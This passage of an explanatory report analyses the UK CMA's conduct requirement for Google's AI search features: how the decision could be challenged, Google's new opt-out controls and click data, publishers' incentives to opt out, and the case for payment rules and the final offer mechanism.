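Google and publishers can both challenge the requirement. Under section 103, anyone with "a sufficient interest" can ask the Tribunal to review almost any CMA decision under the digital markets part of the Act, including a decision not to act. The newspaper could therefore challenge a refusal to investigate its complaint. The Act leaves the time limit for applications to the Tribunal's rules. The CMA's page for the requirement mentions no challenge to the June decision, but this is weak evidence that none has been made, because the Tribunal announces new cases itself.

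The Tribunal applies the principles of judicial review. It asks whether the CMA understood its legal powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable authority could reach, not whether the Tribunal would have made the same choice.

Google would therefore have a better chance of challenging the CMA's reading of the Act than its economics. The Tribunal would decide for itself whether a publisher "uses" AI Overviews for the purposes of section 20(3)(d), because that is a question of law. It would probably not overturn a forecast, such as that the requirement would preserve 0.2% of publishers' revenue, unless the CMA's reasoning was irrational. Google could still challenge the CMA's refusal to gather more evidence on how much publishers depend on traffic from Google. But it would have to show that no reasonable authority could have decided without that evidence, which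 is much harder than showing that better evidence was available.

A publisher that wanted a stricter rule could argue that the CMA gave inadequate reasons for a refusal, such as its decision not to require separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. If the publisher won, the Tribunal could quash all or part of the decision and direct the CMA to reconsider, but it could not write the stricter rule itself. Challenging a part that the rest depended on would be risky, because publishers could lose protection while the CMA made a new decision.

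The requirement stays in force during a challenge unless the Tribunal directs otherwise. Google would therefore have to keep offering the controls while it argued that the CMA had no power to demand them. Either side could, with permission, appeal on a point of law to the Court of Appeal, or to the Court of Session in a Scottish case.

Google would have a fuller right of appeal against a fine. Section 103 excludes penalties from this kind of review, and section 89 applies the appeal procedure in the Enterprise Act 2002 instead. Google could dispute both the decision to impose a fine and its size, and the Tribunal could substitute a smaller sum. If a case ended in both a finding of breach and a fine, the Tribunal would review the finding for legal error but could reconsider the fine itself. Google would therefore have an incentive to put as much of its argument as possible into the appeal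 against the fine, for example by claiming that an unclear Notice gave it a reasonable excuse.

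## Google's new controls in practice, and the question of payment

Google had most of its new controls running before they were required. In March 2026 it announced that it was developing a way for sites to opt out of AI features in search. On 3 June, the day the CMA imposed the requirement, Google began testing the control with a limited number of UK sites. By the time the duties took effect on 3 December, websites in every country could use it.

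### What Google released from June to December

The control is a setting in Google's Search Console dashboard. Google said in its June announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, that sites that opted out would get no traffic from AI features in search, and that it would not use their choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. It planned to test the control in the UK before offering it globally.

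Google began acting on publishers' choices on 17 June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026). Some American site owners had the setting by 9 July. Google opened it to all websites on 31 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026).

The July 2026 version of Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, describes three options. "Include" is the default, so a publisher that does nothing stays in AI answers. "Exclude" removes a site's content and links from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. "Inherit" makes one part of a site follow the choice made for a larger part.

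Google's inherit option lets publishers treat directories differently. In Search Console, a "property" can be a whole domain or everything under an address such as example.com/news/. A newspaper can register its news directory as a separate property and exclude it from AI search while keeping its recipes included.

A change usually takes a few days to take effect. According to Google's help page, content drops out one to two days after the new setting is live, but some pages take longer because Google holds copies across its systems. A page-level control would have to work faster to protect breaking news. The PPA has asked the CMA to clarify how page-level control will work.

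Google's help page mentions no limit based on the reader's location, so Google seems to apply a publisher's choice to searches everywhere. The Notice protects content only in AI answers shown in the UK. Google's approach is simpler than the CMA required, and most publishers that want to leave AI answers will prefer it. But a British publisher with many American readers apparently can't leave them in the UK and stay in them in the US.

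Google launched its reports on AI features alongside the control. At first they showed only impressions, which a site could break down by page, country, device and date, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). Google added clicks and click-through rates on 1 December, two days before it had to provide them, according to Schwartz's *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026). Google is also grouping the searches that lead to AI answers into topics. It said that privacy reasons prevented it from showing individual queries.

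### Comparison with the Notice

The table compares these releases with the duties in the Notice. It covers only the tools Google has announced, and the CMA has not yet publicly assessed whether they work.

| Duty (paragraph of the Notice) | What Google offered by 3 December 2026 | Remaining gap or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Control over grounding in search (3) | The new setting in Search Console | One choice covers all AI features in search |
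| Control over training, and over grounding outside search (3) | Google-Extended | One choice covers all of these uses |
| Control by directory (4) | Separate properties in Search Console | Changes can take several days |
| Control by page (4) | Not due until 3 March 2027 | Speed and design |
| Updating controls and not circumventing them (5) | A promise to update the list of features | Outsiders can't see how Google acquires content |
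| Explanations (6) | Help pages on each control | Treatment of ordinary features inside AI answers |
| Engagement figures (7) | Impressions, clicks and click-through rates | Identifying AI visits in a publisher's own analytics |
| Attribution (8) | Links in answers, and a page on attribution and factuality | Whether the credits are accurate |
| No penalty for opting out (9) | A statement that the choice does not affect ranking elsewhere | Outsiders can't inspect the ranking systems |

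On paper, Google has closed the gap over fine-tuning by telling publishers to use Google-Extended to limit training of the models behind AI answers in search. The new setting does not affect training, so a publisher that wants to refuse every AI use has to change two controls in different places.

Compliance is hardest to judge from outside when it comes to the engagement figures. Publishers should also be able to identify visits from AI features in their own analytics. In August, Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reported that ordinary analytics tools could not attribute visits to AI Overviews or AI Mode. In December, Schwartz describes new figures inside Search Console, which can record clicks but not what readers do afterwards.

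Google does not yet supply the new figures through the connection other software uses to collect Search Console data (Wilson-Beales, 2026, *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*), so a publisher with dozens of sites has to read them in the dashboard or export them by hand.

### The first click figures

Alongside the new data, Google said that its AI features were sending "billions of clicks to the web every week". It added that half of the sites with daily impressions in those features had a higher click-through rate there than in search overall.

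That figure is only limited reassurance, because about half of the sites did no better and a hobby blog counts as much as a national newspaper. The comparison is also with each site's average across all of search, including listings far down the page that hardly anyone clicks. A site that usually ranks low could easily do better as one of a few sources in an AI Overview.

Early checks by outsiders are mixed. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) covers ten sites and reports that AI features had less than half the click-through rate of web search. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) collects reports from site owners, some of whom had worse rates in AI features, some the same and some better. Wilson-Beales found that between two periods, AI impressions rose on every site he checked, while click-through rates fell on most.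 He warned that his sites were not a fair sample, and the other two samples were not fair either.

These figures still leave out the readers who stopped at the AI answer. Wilson-Beales suggests adding up a site's clicks from AI features to estimate the traffic "exposed" by opting out. The actual loss should be smaller, because some of the readers who click those links would use the ordinary listing instead, and a few who now stop at the AI answer might return to the site.

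Evidence from publishers that have opted out would be better, but in August Search Engine Journal wrote that the numbers needed to settle the question did not exist yet. It also wrote that NewzDash, which tracks how visible news sites are in search, planned to test the effect of opting out. Google's January compliance report should include the first official count of opt-outs, but the count won't show what happened to those publishers' traffic.

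### Why a publisher may not want to leave alone

The main criticism of the requirement is that publishers can't realistically opt out. Several respondents to the consultation told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent, and readers rely on them so much, that publishers might feel unable to do so. Davies and Cohen, who had proposed mandatory licensing to the CMA, also argued in a journal article that an opt-out would not protect publishers' business models or give them a meaningful choice. Davies worked at Google as a software engineer until 2022.

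Suppose two competing magazines, Alpha and Beta, have equally good guides to replacing a boiler, and no other site covers the subject. They share 600 visits a month when the results page has no AI Overview and 400 when it has one. These numbers are invented, but the fall of a third is slightly smaller than the one Agarwal and Sen measured.

| Monthly visits | Beta stays in | Beta opts out |
|---|---|---|
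| **Alpha stays in** | Alpha 200, Beta 200 | Alpha 230, Beta 170 |
| **Alpha opts out** | Alpha 170, Beta 230 | Alpha 300, Beta 300 |

If only Alpha opts out, Google writes the overview from Beta's guide, and 30 of Alpha's visits go to Beta. If both opt out, Google has nothing to write an overview from, and each magazine gets 300 visits. Both would therefore like to opt out together, but whichever opts out first loses readers until the other does too. They can't safely agree to opt out on the same day, because competition law restricts agreements between competitors.

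The result changes if a boiler manufacturer also has a guide and is happy for Google to use it, because it earns money from boilers, not page views. Google can then write an overview whatever the magazines do. If both magazines leave, each might get 170 visits instead of 300, and either could do better by going back in. Alpha now does better by staying, whether or not Beta stays.

A lot of the web resembles the second case, where many sites offer much the same information and at least one gains from being in AI answers. A newspaper with an exclusive investigation is in a much stronger position, at least until other sites repeat its findings. Directory-level control lets the newspaper withhold its investigations without giving up links to its recipes.

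The CMA accepted that publishers had reason for concern but maintained that the requirement would help to correct the imbalance in bargaining power. The example shows why this is partly right. Before the requirement, Alpha could leave AI Overviews completely only by damaging or giving up its search listing, and it might have lost nearly all of its 200 visits. Now it would lose 30, so its threat to leave is more believable.

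But a threat to opt out only works if carrying it out would harm Google, and Google loses very little if Alpha leaves and Beta's guide is just as good. So the requirement probably improves the bargaining position of publishers whose content Google can't replace, or of large groups of publishers, much more than that of a typical small site. The CMA would have made a stronger argument if it had said which publishers it expected to gain.

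### AI agents and Top Stories

The changes to search that Google announced on 19 May 2026, including AI agents, could make opting out more damaging for publishers. The CMA said in its June press release that these changes could "fundamentally change how search results are presented", and that the requirement would apply to them.

A publisher can opt out and keep its place in the ordinary results, but that place will bring fewer readers if those results move further down the page or fewer people look at them.

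This may already be happening with Top Stories, the box of news headlines that the CMA counts as part of Google Search. According to Search Engine Journal, NewzDash found that when results for trending news topics contained a Top Stories box, the box was inside the AI Overview 17.46% of the time in the UK and 15.5% in the US. NewzDash, which sells tracking services to news publishers, did not publish its sample sizes.

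NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, expects a publisher that opts out to lose its place in those boxes. Google has not confirmed this. If Shehata is right, a newspaper that withholds its content from AI answers could also lose an ordinary headline link.

It is unclear whether that would break the ban on penalties. The ban's example of a penalty concerns search results outside AI features, and Google could argue that a box inside an AI Overview is part of an AI feature. The newspaper could reply that it had refused only training and grounding, the uses the Notice covers, and that a headline link is neither. Google's argument fits the wording of the example, but the newspaper's fits the purpose of the ban better. If Google could turn ordinary features into AI features by moving them, it could make publishers lose more by opting out without changing anyone's ranking.

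### Google's pilot deals

Google pays some publishers for AI uses of their content, under pilot deals that it negotiates itself. In June the New York Post reported that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from these deals if they opted out of AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*).

The requirement would probably allow this, since Google may negotiate over the use of the controls. It is also hard to object if Google declines to pay for content a publisher has withheld. The argument would be different if Google also cancelled an unrelated contract, because that would look like a penalty. In any case, the duties were not yet in force in June.

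Such a deal could be good for a publisher that gets a fair price. But if the publisher promises to stay in AI Overviews, it gives up the threat of opting out, which was supposed to help it get that price. The terms also matter to publishers without a deal, because each large publisher that stays makes it easier for Google to do without the others.

A panel at Press Gazette's AI Summit in London on 30 June discussed what publishers should do next. Tobitt reports the view that it would be a "travesty" if none of them used the opt-out. Eugene Huang, a co-founder of the AI company Prorata, which sponsored the panel, called the CMA's decision "pretty historic" but accepted that it did not give publishers everything they wanted.

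### Why Google does not have to pay

The most obvious omission was a payment mechanism. Steptoe writes in *The Tiger Awakes* that its absence limits the requirement's practical impact.

The CMA could not simply have added a duty to pay, because none of the three permitted types of requirement it relied on gives it an obvious basis for regulating a price. To require payment, it would have to rely on section 20(2)(a) of the Act, which covers rules obliging a firm to "trade on fair and reasonable terms".

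The CMA chose to try opt-out controls before payment rules. If publishers can refuse to let Google use their content in AI search, they may be able to negotiate payment themselves, and the CMA avoids deciding what that content is worth to Google. In January it said it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on fair and reasonable terms.

Publishers objected to the delay. The News Media Association wrote in *Publisher Controls CR* that it risked leaving the imbalance in bargaining power "unresolved". Impress and the Independent Media Association called the delay "not only disappointing but dangerous", and said some of the publishers they represent get up to 90% of their traffic from search. DMG Media and Which? also asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms.

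The CMA's preference for waiting is reasonable in principle, because it can't know whether control is enough until publishers have had it for a while. But twelve months from January 2026 ends less than two months after most of the duties took effect, and before page-level control is due. Twelve months from the June decision would give the CMA about three months of evidence on page-level control.

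The CMA has since said that it could act sooner. In its June decision, it said it would, if needed, bring forward work on measures to ensure a "fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, was more specific in a letter to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 13 July. She wrote that the CMA would monitor the effect on publishers' pay and was ready to bring forward further measures, "including work on payment for content if needed", but she did not propose any.

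### Fair terms and the final offer mechanism

A rule under section 20(2)(a) could cover more than price. It might require Google to negotiate in good faith, offer similar terms to similar publishers, or share the data a publisher needs to value its content. The CMA would have to define the rule carefully, because "fair and reasonable" has no fixed meaning for web content used in AI answers. Google might argue that a fair price is close to zero because it sends visitors to publishers, and a publisher might respond that it loses visitors to AI answers.

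The rule would also have to address Google's option not to buy a publisher's content. If Google had to pay only for the content it used, it could stop using content from publishers that asked for too much. Alpha would then be outside AI Overviews anyway, with 170 visits and no payment.

If a payment dispute continues, the Act provides a last resort called the final offer mechanism. Each side submits the payment terms it would accept, and the CMA must choose one of the two offers rather than set a figure in between. For example, if a newspaper asks for £5 million a year, Google offers £500,000 and the CMA thinks the content is worth about £2 million, Google's offer is closer and may win. A request for £3 million would have been closer than Google's offer, so both sides have a reason to make moderate offers.

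The CMA can't use the mechanism until several things have happened. Under section 38 of the Act and the provisions that lead up to it:

1. The CMA must have imposed a conduct requirement to trade on fair and reasonable terms.
2. It must have found that Google broke that requirement, and made a final enforcement order.
3. Google must then have broken the order by failing to agree fair and reasonable payment terms.
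4. The CMA must consider that its other digital markets powers could not deal with the breach satisfactorily within a reasonable time.

The Publisher Conduct Requirement does not meet the first condition, and the process would be slow. The CMA took about four months to go from its January consultation to the June decision. A breach investigation can take six months, and the Act allows another six for the final offer process. Together these come to about 16 months, not counting the time to prepare the proposal, make the enforcement order and establish that Google had broken it.

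Google could also stop the process at any stage by complying, so the CMA may never choose between two offers. A payment rule's effect would then depend mainly on how clearly the CMA defined fair terms in the rule and in any enforcement order.
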